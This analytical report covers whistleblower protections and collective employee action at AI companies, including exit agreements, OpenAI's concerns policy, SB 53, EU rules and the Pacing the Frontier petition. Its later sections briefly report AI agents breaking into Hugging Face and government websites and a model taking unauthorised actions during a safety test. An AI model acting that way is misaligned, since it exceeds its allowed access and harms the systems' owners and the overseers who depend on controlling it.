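Many OpenAI researchers post publicly about AI risk, so an outsider could measure part of the chilling effect without the company's help by counting how many did so in the eight weeks before 1 October and in the eight weeks after. Researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind could serve as a comparison, because interest in the subject was changing everywhere that autumn. Silence inside the company is harder to study, because a fall in internal reports means little without a second source, such as the number of faults that outside assessors found but no employee had reported.

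Famous cases are a poor guide to the risk of speaking up. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies. Of the publicly named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These cases all involved serious corporate wrongdoing that became public, so the figure is weak evidence of what happens to an engineer who reports a faulty safety test to a manager.

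Employees who rely on the news to learn what happens to people who raise concerns will overestimate the risk of dismissal, even if every report is accurate. Imagine a company whose employees raise 500 concerns in a year, of which five end in the employee's dismissal. Reporters hear about four of those five but only about one in 100 of the rest, because someone whose manager quickly fixed the problem has little reason to call a journalist. If reporters publish a story on each case they hear about, four of the nine stories, or 44%, involve a dismissal, although only 1% of all the concerns led to one.

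News coverage can also understate harm. Employees who accept a settlement and sign a confidentiality agreement, or who miss a promotion and suspect the reason, may never appear in the news. The 1% in the example counts only dismissals, so the share of employees who suffered some penalty could be much higher.

A company that treats most concerns well could correct exaggerated fears by publishing how many concerns it received, how many it upheld, and how many of the people who raised them had left within a year. Totals from a few hundred cases would not identify anyone. Someone other than the company's managers should check the figures so that staff have a reason to believe them. The figures could also reveal a problem, for example if employees who raise concerns leave at three times the rate of their colleagues.

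## Reporting channels, contracts and the law

An engineer who doesn't trust her managers may still raise a concern if a rule stops them from punishing her for it. Company policies and whistleblower laws are meant to provide this protection. Contracts can instead discourage employees from speaking up, and the campaign for new legal protection in AI began largely in response to the contracts that OpenAI gave to departing staff.

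### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad secrecy terms and a *non-disparagement agreement*, which forbids current or former employees from criticising the firm. Those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that the terms had no end date and covered criticism based on public facts. Unlike an ordinary confidentiality agreement, which protects secrets, these terms would have barred a former employee from saying that a safety test published on OpenAI's own website looked weak.

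Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's terms, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Publicity changed the company's position, since the law gave Kokotajlo very little to rely on.

A contract like this can silence people even if a court would probably refuse to enforce it. Someone with $2 million at stake who sees a 10% chance of losing it over one critical interview faces an expected loss of $200,000, plus any legal fees. As Bullock and Arnold note, OpenAI's promise left other developers free to offer their staff the same terms.

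### The "Right to Warn" letter

The open letter of June 2024, whose 13 signatories included Kokotajlo, was titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. To make no agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and not to take vested benefits from people who criticise.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
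3. To let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed. In return, the signatories agreed that people should try an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, before going public. They thought existing law was no substitute because whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", and many of the dangers they feared did not involve breaking the law.

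### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI (2026) published a revised *Raising Concerns Policy* on 12 January 2026. It applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It defines an AI safety concern broadly, as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, including concerns about biased output or gaps in testing. "Good faith" means a reasonable belief, so the policy can protect an employee who turns out to be wrong.

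OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussions with the people doing the work, because the questions require a lot of context. Anyone uncomfortable with that can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous channel created in April 2024. Compliance consults specialists and may pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

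The procedure for a safety concern is much looser than the procedure for misconduct such as fraud or harassment:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the review | To find out whether someone broke a law or policy | To find out whether the right people decided with enough information |
| Formal investigation | Yes, for credible allegations | No |
| Check for conflicts of interest | Before assigning the report | None stated |
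| Timing | Acknowledgement within 2 business days as a target; normally an update within 30 days | Notice when the review ends |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible for some concerns, 30 to 45 days after closing | None stated |

Suppose a team skips a test for dangerous capabilities and an employee reports that the model may be unsafe. The review could end once Compliance establishes that a vice-president knew about the missing test and approved the launch anyway. The procedure doesn't require anyone to decide whether the vice-president was right. But if the employee accuses a colleague of intentionally breaking a safety policy, that counts as reporting misconduct, which can lead to an investigation. This gives employees a reason to present a worry about a model as an accusation against a person.

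The distinction makes some sense, because experts can disagree about a model's safety when nobody has done anything wrong, and a disciplinary inquiry is a poor way to settle a technical question. But the policy could have kept the informal review and still promised written reasons and an appeal.

OpenAI defines *retaliation* as any adverse action against someone for using the policy, or any action meant to discourage people from raising concerns in good faith. This includes dismissal, demotion, harassment and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone, but not "honest feedback or performance management". The exclusion is reasonable, since managers still need to be able to address poor work by someone who has raised a concern. But an employee who gets a bad review a month after objecting to a launch has to show that the review wasn't honest.

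An employee may go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first. The company's examples include regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not journalists or outside evaluators such as METR, although an appendix notes that EU law sometimes protects public disclosure. The policy doesn't protect former employees outside the EU, which is a strange gap given how the controversy started. OpenAI has gone furthest on the second of the letter's four requests by providing an anonymous reporting channel, but reports go to its own Compliance team rather than to an independent organisation.

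The policy's examples of misconduct include improper access to systems, "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and the unauthorised use of other communication channels. These are similar to OpenAI's reported allegations against the three safety researchers dismissed in October 2026. The company therefore had written rules on these subjects, but the policy doesn't explain how much an employee could tell an invited investigator.

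OpenAI's whistleblowing policy is difficult to compare with those of other developers. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of six leading AI companies that had published its policy, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were among those that had not. That count is more than a year old. An unpublished policy may be better than OpenAI's, but an engineer choosing between job offers can't find out, and outsiders can't point out its gaps.

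### Where known whistleblowers went first

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, has collected more than 70 cases from AI and technology firms. By March 2026 it had published 22 of them, six named and 16 anonymous. The named cases cover Kokotajlo and the letter, Gebru, Jack Poulson at Google, Lukasz Krupski at Tesla, Frances Haugen at Facebook and Shane Jones at Microsoft.

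By the initiative's labels, Gebru, Poulson, Krupski and Jones reported internally first, while Haugen and the letter's signatories went outside. Six cases are too few for a meaningful percentage. All six also became public, so the review leaves out anyone whose manager fixed the problem and can't show that internal channels usually fail. It does count against the idea that whistleblowers go straight to the press.

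The initiative also reports that every named case had an effect on the company, but it counts public scrutiny as an effect, and all of these cases were public. Some of the other outcomes are more impressive. They include a recall of two million Teslas and changes to a Microsoft image generator after Jones warned about violent and harmful pictures. Jones still worked at Microsoft when the initiative published his case. (It invited the whistleblowers to comment on their case studies and did not contact the companies.)

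### California's SB 53

A *protected disclosure* is a report of wrongdoing or danger that an employer may not legally punish someone for making. American law has no general rule of this kind for private companies. California's main whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers reports of lawbreaking, so it does not cover reports about a release that is dangerous but legal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of listed companies who report securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

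California added protection for some AI employees through a law that its governor signed in September 2025. The definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, decide how much it is worth:

- A *frontier developer* is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.
- A *covered employee* is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".
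- A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

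A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger from such a risk, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists.

The threshold excludes many harms. If a chatbot encouraged 60 vulnerable users to harm themselves in 60 separate conversations, these would not count as a single incident, and the model would probably not have done any of the three listed things. Discrimination by a model also falls far short of the threshold. Sayidali and colleagues make a similar criticism, that people can safely mention a danger only if it is enormous.

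The rule on who qualifies has also drawn criticism. In December 2025, Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The final text doesn't cover a product engineer who happens to discover a catastrophic danger, because looking for such dangers isn't her job. Contractors aren't covered either, because the definition doesn't mention them.

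"Illusion" is too strong, though, because SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. A company that skips a test its framework promises has broken the law, even if the promise was voluntary. Under section 1102.5, any employee can report the violation and be protected from retaliation, without having to show how many people it could kill. This gives developers some reason to make their frameworks vague, but they also face public pressure to keep them specific.

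The provisions on proof may matter most. A covered employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This gives the developer a strong reason to produce records of how it treated other people who broke the same rule.

Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. A director accused in a report does not have to receive it. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel and the duty to post notices of employees' rights. OpenAI's published policy does not mention monthly updates, although the company may provide them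 under another procedure.

SB 53 forbids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the officials and colleagues it lists. The act would not have outlawed most of what OpenAI's exit agreements did. A company could still forbid a departing researcher to criticise it in an interview without breaking the act, as long as the contract allowed those reports.

### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to anyone reporting an infringement of the act. This protection applies from 2 August 2026. The EU has amended the act to delay parts of it, but the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps that date as the general starting date, and Article 87 is not among the exceptions.

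The delay still affects what people can report. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties for many high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. Software that screens job applicants is in this group. An engineer who finds that such software treats some accents unfairly has the right to report a breach of the AI Act, but the company cannot breach the high-risk duties before they start. Existing EU rules on data protection or product safety might cover the problem instead. The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so reports about breaches of those duties can already qualify.

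The EU protects many more people than California does. Koivula and Koch list employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as protected. These people can report inside the organisation or to an authority. According to the summary for European staff in OpenAI's policy, they may also be able to go public if an earlier report produced no appropriate action in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. This provision for going public is the closest any of these laws comes to the letter's fourth request.

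The EU's AI Office also has an online reporting tool. According to the law firm Kinstellar, people can use it anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Its main limit is that a report has to concern a breach of EU law, so, like California's older statute, it doesn't cover concerns that a lawful model is dangerous.

### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would fill that gap, but it remains a proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gives it a better chance of becoming law because Congress has to pass that bill.

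The act would cover current and former employees and contractors of any employer. They could report a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The act sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. Workers could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem.

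An employee who won would get their job back and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration. Bullock and Arnold consider this a light burden on companies, which would only have to refrain from retaliating. They concede that the act would not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, but a broader law might let an aggrieved employee hand trade secrets to a competitor.

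The bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is a weakness. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes deleting it because it is undefined and could give employees something more to prove. An employee who spots a danger on Monday and tells a regulator on Tuesday might have to show that the company had already responded badly, even though it had barely had time to respond. The initiative wants the bill to pass and proposes the change to strengthen it.

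| | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | Yes, for the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | No |
| Who | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers of most kinds, including former staff and contractors | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | Breaches of EU law | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, badly handled dangers |
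| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, certain people in the company | The company, authorities, sometimes the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people in the company |

### Would these laws have protected the people in this report's main cases?

None of the three laws applied when Lemoine and Gebru lost their jobs. If all three had been in force throughout, and Google and OpenAI had both counted as frontier developers, each person would have had a claim only if the law covered them, they had reported the right kind of problem to the right recipient, and they had suffered because of that report.

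| | SB 53 | EU rules | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemoine | No | Almost certainly not | Not for sentience; possibly for religious discrimination |
| Gebru | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Probably not |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Not for talking to METR; possibly for warnings to managers | Doubtful | Not for talking to METR; possibly for warnings to managers |

Lemoine would not meet two of SB 53's conditions for whistleblower protection. His job was to test for bias, not to manage catastrophic risks, and a wrong done to LaMDA would not count as injury to 50 people. The EU rules would not protect him either. The AI Act contains no duty towards AI systems and exempts most research and testing before a product reaches the market. The whistleblower directive applies through the national laws of member states, and Lemoine worked in the United States.

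He would be a covered individual under the federal bill, which permits disclosures to members of Congress. His claim of religious discrimination received the least attention but has the best legal prospects. Sentience is not a danger to public safety, but religious discrimination is illegal, and the bill covers violations of federal law "committed during the development" of AI. It is uncertain whether a court would extend those words to an employment dispute in an AI team. If it did, and if the documents he gave to a senator's office on 5 June concerned discrimination, the timing would help him, because Google suspended him the next day. Google could answer that he had also shown an internal tool to a reporter, which the bill does not protect.

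Gebru led research on the social harms of AI, which probably wouldn't make her a covered employee in California. Her paper discussed energy use, unexamined training text and misleading fluency in language models generally. It didn't allege that Google had broken a law or that one system posed a specific danger, and an academic conference isn't a permitted recipient. American discrimination law already forbids employers to punish people for opposing discrimination. Her email to colleagues about the treatment of marginalised groups would probably have given her a better claim under that law than under any of the three laws discussed here, though Google would have said that it objected to a manager telling staff to stop their work.

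Korbak, Wang and Balesni come closest to qualifying under California's law. Their job was to assess dangerous behaviour in models, so they were very likely covered employees. Korbak was METR's contact for its investigation of a break-in by AI agents, and a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is one of the dangers the law lists. The danger less clearly reached the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but the law counts foreseeable risks as well as actual damage, and a court might accept that agents able to break into one company could do far worse elsewhere.

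METR is a private non-profit, so telling it about a danger is not a protected disclosure under SB 53 or the federal bill, even though OpenAI had invited it in. Public posts on X don't qualify either. The EU rules would protect the researchers only if they worked in a member state and had reported a breach of the AI Act. A confidential conversation with an evaluator is not a report to an authority, and it is not clearly a public disclosure.

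They would have a better claim if they had given the same warnings to their managers and could show that those warnings contributed to the dismissals. If they showed this in court under SB 53, OpenAI would have to prove its reasons for dismissing them. The company said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and the Associated Press reported that it gave no more specific reasons. Wang's case would still be the hardest to win if OpenAI dismissed her only for opening an executive's email, because that wasn't a disclosure.

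The list of permitted recipients is based on an older idea of who investigates companies. Regulators still have few people who can examine a frontier model, and developers increasingly rely on outside evaluators to do it. A narrow amendment could protect people who give accurate answers to an evaluator that the company has appointed and bound to secrecy. Trade secrets would be as safe as before, because the evaluator would already have a duty to keep them.

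### Why people may not use the channels they have

An employee deciding whether to speak can't look up the answer to an exercise like the one above. If she is 80% sure of each of the four elements, and they are independent, her chance of having a valid claim is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Many people would sensibly keep quiet at those odds, even if they found each step reassuring.

Legal protection is also slow. Under the federal bill, a dismissed employee would complain to the Department of Labor and might have to wait 180 days before going to court. Someone whose visa depends on her job could have had to leave the country by then. SB 53 can help sooner, because a judge can order temporary relief while the case continues. In deciding whether to order it, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

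An anonymous report can still reveal who wrote it. OpenAI promises that it can't use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify anyone, but a useful report has to contain details. If only four people saw a test result and two of them have defended the launch in meetings, a manager can narrow the source to the other two. A vaguer report would be safer for the employee, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate misconduct reports that are too vague. Staff may also wonder how hard the company looks for people who talk. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's collection of anonymous cases includes a report that OpenAI built a tool that uses internal Slack messages and email to find out which employees had access to leaked information. Such a tool isn't aimed at people who use the official line, but employees may not feel sure that it won't be used against them.

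A reporting channel may seem pointless even if it fully protects employees from punishment, because rules can ensure that a director receives a report but can't make the director believe it. This matters most for people with little standing, whose concerns colleagues may already have dismissed in ordinary discussion. If the Compliance team then asks those same colleagues for their expert opinion, the formal process will probably produce the same answer more slowly. A blind review by another team would give these employees a better reason to use the channel.

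The rules probably help most in teams that are neither fully open nor hostile, where an employee is willing to speak but wants some assurance first. People who can argue openly with their colleagues rarely need the hotline, and using it can look like an accusation against friends. People in hostile teams need it more but have less reason to trust it. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year on the reports that covered employees have made. This will provide a little evidence on where the rules help, but like any count of complaints, the figures will be hard to interpret on their own.

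## When employees object together

When Lemoine emailed 200 colleagues about LaMDA, nobody replied, and Google could treat the matter as one man's problem. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed a petition about the speed of AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. The signers had a stronger case than Lemoine, and some of their employers already agreed with them, but companies can also listen to a concern simply because many employees share it.

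### Why a group is harder to ignore

Managers can put one person's objection down to eccentricity or a grudge. That explanation becomes less believable with each extra name, and no firm can suggest mental health leave to a thousand people. Signing together also reduces the risk to each person. Suppose a firm would dismiss up to ten critics before the bad publicity and lost work became too costly. If it picks them at random, each of 20 signers has a 50% chance of losing their job, but each of 1,000 signers has only a 1% chance. (Organisers run a higher risk, because a firm that wants to make an example of someone won't pick at random.)

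A petition also shows employees what their colleagues think. Imagine twelve engineers who all doubt that a model is safe and would each say so publicly if at least five others did. None of them knows about the rest, so all twelve keep quiet. If an organiser collects names privately and publishes them only once there are six, all twelve can sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

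In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted Google and OpenAI to accept military uses of AI that Anthropic had refused. Employees of both companies responded with an open letter, quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), which accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." The organisers verified each signature but let signers stay anonymous, so cautious employees could also be counted. Nearly a thousand people eventually signed, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, although both companies were reportedly negotiating for the work Anthropic had turned down.

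### The bargaining argument

Numbers matter most when a firm depends on people it can't easily replace. The argument that such a firm will give way to a group of its employees has six premises, and each can fail:

1. The firm needs the group's work. This fails if they work on something that the firm can delay or drop.
2. The firm can't replace them quickly. This fails when many qualified people want the jobs, or when AI can do the work.
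3. Enough of them would stop work or leave if the firm refused. This fails if signers only want to state an opinion, or if visas, debts or unvested shares tie them to the job.
4. Managers believe that they would. This fails if everyone went quietly back to work after the last petition.
5. Losing them would cost the firm more than meeting the demand. This fails if they want the firm to give up something very valuable.
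6. The firm has the power to meet the demand. This fails if only a government, or all the competing firms together, could do so.

The premise that employees are hard to replace looks strong for leading AI researchers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that departures from Google DeepMind had raised doubts about whether it could win the AI race. The premise is weaker for most other petition signers, such as recruiters and salespeople.

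Whether a firm should agree to employees' demands depends partly on how much money it would give up. Suppose, using invented figures, that 4,000 employees object to a contract, that 2% of them would leave over it, and that each departure would cost the firm $500,000 in recruitment and delay. Keeping the contract would then cost $40 million. A firm that expects to make $10 million from the contract should drop it, but a firm that expects $200 million should keep it unless at least 400 of the employees who objected, or 10%, would leave.

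OpenAI employees objected together in November 2023, after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs and OpenAI could hardly have operated without them. Altman was back within five days. But the board was responsible for overseeing Altman, and had dismissed him saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Staff can use the same leverage against the people responsible for restraining a company as against those who want to move too fast.

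### Project Maven and the 2024 protests at Google

The best-known success of employees acting together in AI is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel its part in the project and to promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out the next year, and a week later it published its AI Principles, which ruled out developing AI for weapons.

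The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, although some at Google expected far more later. Google was also competing hard for AI researchers, and it could meet most of the employees' demand by itself. But the victory was limited, because other contractors continued the work and the protest mostly changed who built the software. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. It had written the promise itself and could delete it without anyone else's agreement, and by then staff had less power to object.

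Google responded very differently in April 2024 to protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government that it shared with Amazon. Dozens of employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California, including the office of the head of Google's cloud business, to demand that the company drop the contract. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 50 in all, and kept the contract.

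Google said that the dismissed employees had disrupted the offices and made colleagues feel unsafe. The organisers said that some of those dismissed had only been bystanders, which Google denied. Occupying an executive's office is a much clearer breach of the rules than signing a letter, so the dismissals don't show that Google would have punished employees for signing one. If bystanders did lose their jobs, however, Google punished people for being near a protest, and their colleagues would sensibly keep away from the next one.

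The two outcomes fit the bargaining argument, because in 2024 far fewer people were demanding that Google give up far more money. Google had also cut about 12,000 jobs the year before, so its employees had good reason to think it could replace them without much trouble. But the protesters' methods and Google's rules on political debate had also changed, and two cases aren't enough to tell which difference mattered most.

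### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

The 2026 petition was much less confrontational. Its signers wrote that leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Because competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

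The signers wanted the option of a pause, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause".

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on 28 July, the day of publication, when it had 1,134 signers. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 at smaller AI developers and firms such as Microsoft and Amazon. About a quarter were anonymous. The named signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Jacob Coxon and Jasmine Wang, who both left their companies that autumn, also signed. The programmer Simon Willison gave a total of 1,324 by early August. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues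 give the number of OpenAI signers as 394 and credit Wang with coining the term "pacing".

The signers were still a small minority at each company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The later figure of 394 would be just under 4% of OpenAI. Such counts are rough and include many people who don't work on research. Mowshowitz also notes that a much larger share of the best-known people had signed. Nobody can tell how many of the others disagreed, were afraid to sign or never saw the petition.

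Anthropic supported the petition and linked it to its own research on self-improving AI. OpenAI agreed that the world might at some point need to control the pace, and offered to help with work led by the US government. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued the same day that preaching doom and centralising control were the greater danger, even though his chief scientist had signed the petition.

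| Case | Demand | Who objected | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Leave the project; never build warfare technology | About 4,000 signers | Google let the contract lapse and ruled out weapons | Others did the work; Google dropped the promise in 2025 |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Reinstate him; board to resign | Over 700 of about 770 staff | OpenAI's board gave way | Altman returned within five days |
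| Project Nimbus, 2024 | Drop the contract | Dozens at sit-ins | Google dismissed about 50 people | Google kept the contract |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | US support for international tools to control the pace of AI | 1,134 signers on the first day, later over 1,300 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | A voluntary US accord in September, with much narrower terms |

The bargaining argument hardly applies to the 2026 petition. The signers didn't threaten to leave, several of them ran the companies, and the request was addressed to the government, so no company could grant it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post made this point, comparing the petition unfavourably with the letter that brought Altman back. Another, who sometimes talked to policymakers, replied that public statements like this are useful because officials can cite them to justify acting.

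### What the petition changed

Within weeks of the petition, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the petition. A well-known OpenAI employee who uses the pseudonym Roon and had signed the petition asked whether the pauses were a "success story". Anthropic mentioned the petition in its announcement and said it would soon explain how it planned to contribute to coordinated pacing.

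The companies gave a different reason for the pauses. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in had started a broader change in thinking inside the companies (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

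The break-in probably caused both the pauses and much of the support for the petition, so the pauses might have happened even if no one had signed. Comparing companies doesn't settle whether the petition led to the pauses, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both the most signers and the most serious known incidents that summer.

By September it was even harder to separate out the petition's effect. On the 3rd, state lawmakers from New York and elsewhere called the incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Coxon resigned a few days later. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman said the same day that he agreed. On the 25th, OpenAI paused training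 of its most capable models after news that its agents had got into government websites. Four days later, the heads of six companies signed the accord with President Trump, who had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month.

The accord committed companies to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. It did not set up an international way to control the pace of AI, which the petition's signers had requested.

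The petition probably did more to make slowing down respectable to discuss. Before July, an executive who proposed it could expect to be told that competitors would never agree. Afterwards, anyone could point to the chief scientists of three competing companies who wanted it to be possible. Even this effect is partly uncertain, because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an international body with similar powers two weeks before the petition.

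### Why staff spoke so openly in September

In September 2026, several AI company employees took the unusual step of warning the public, under their own names and while keeping their jobs, that their employer's product might kill everyone. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, who led another Anthropic team, wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

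Both were responding to Coxon's resignation, which had made the subject impossible to avoid, but the discussion had already begun. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had written only hours earlier that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. The summer's incidents had given staff something concrete to worry about, and they already knew from the petition that hundreds of colleagues felt the same way.

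Leaders' own warnings almost certainly made it easier to speak. In June, Amodei wrote that "the risks are clearly here", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. In the week before Coxon resigned, Altman said "we are just sailing in unknown waters" in an interview for Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). An employee who says AI is dangerous is then agreeing with the chief executive. Marks wrote that the more senior an employee was, the more concerned they were. This reverses the usual pattern in research on silence, where managers are the ones who don't want bad news.

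Employees also influenced their leaders. Amodei's essay appeared several days after his own staff had publicly agreed with Coxon, and Anthropic would have looked odd if it had said nothing. The proportion of signers was highest at Anthropic, whose chief executive signed the petition. That fits the idea that employees feel freer to speak when their leaders do, but Anthropic also attracts people who were already worried about AI.

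This permission had unwritten limits. Executives had said that AI in general was dangerous and that the race was hard to escape. Accusing one's own company of behaving badly went further, and discussing unreleased models with outsiders went further still. Korbak's September post shows that he thought he could safely criticize OpenAI, but the company dismissed him three weeks later, for what it said were other reasons.

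Sceptics suspected that the warnings were a form of advertising, because calling a product dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies stood to gain. This is a fair question about executives preparing to sell shares to the public. Advertising explains the employees' statements less well, since the posts by Hubinger and Marks criticised their own company's progress. Drake Thomas, who worked on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving. An employee who only wanted the share price to rise could have written something more reassuring.

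### What weakens employees' leverage

Layoffs show employees that a firm can manage without many of them. Meta dismissed nearly 8,000 people in 2026 after projecting at least $125 billion of spending on AI infrastructure that year, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Such cuts weaken the bargaining power of the engineers, moderators and product staff who may be the first to see how a system harms its users. A few hundred researchers may keep theirs, because a firm can lay off thousands of other people while still competing fiercely for them.

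When employees resign in protest, they also leave fewer people to protest later. Suppose that 300 of a firm's 1,000 employees would join a protest. If 100 of them resign and only one in ten of their replacements would protest, 210 potential protesters remain. After two more such rounds, only 30 remain. Threatening to resign is therefore more effective than resigning, as long as managers believe the threat.

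One company can also replace another on a project, as happened with Project Maven. Agreements across companies could prevent this, so the February letter and the July petition both recruited from competitors. But companies that cooperate on such demands take a legal risk. Lau and colleagues report that four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in September, claiming that the companies' coordinated slowdown broke competition law.

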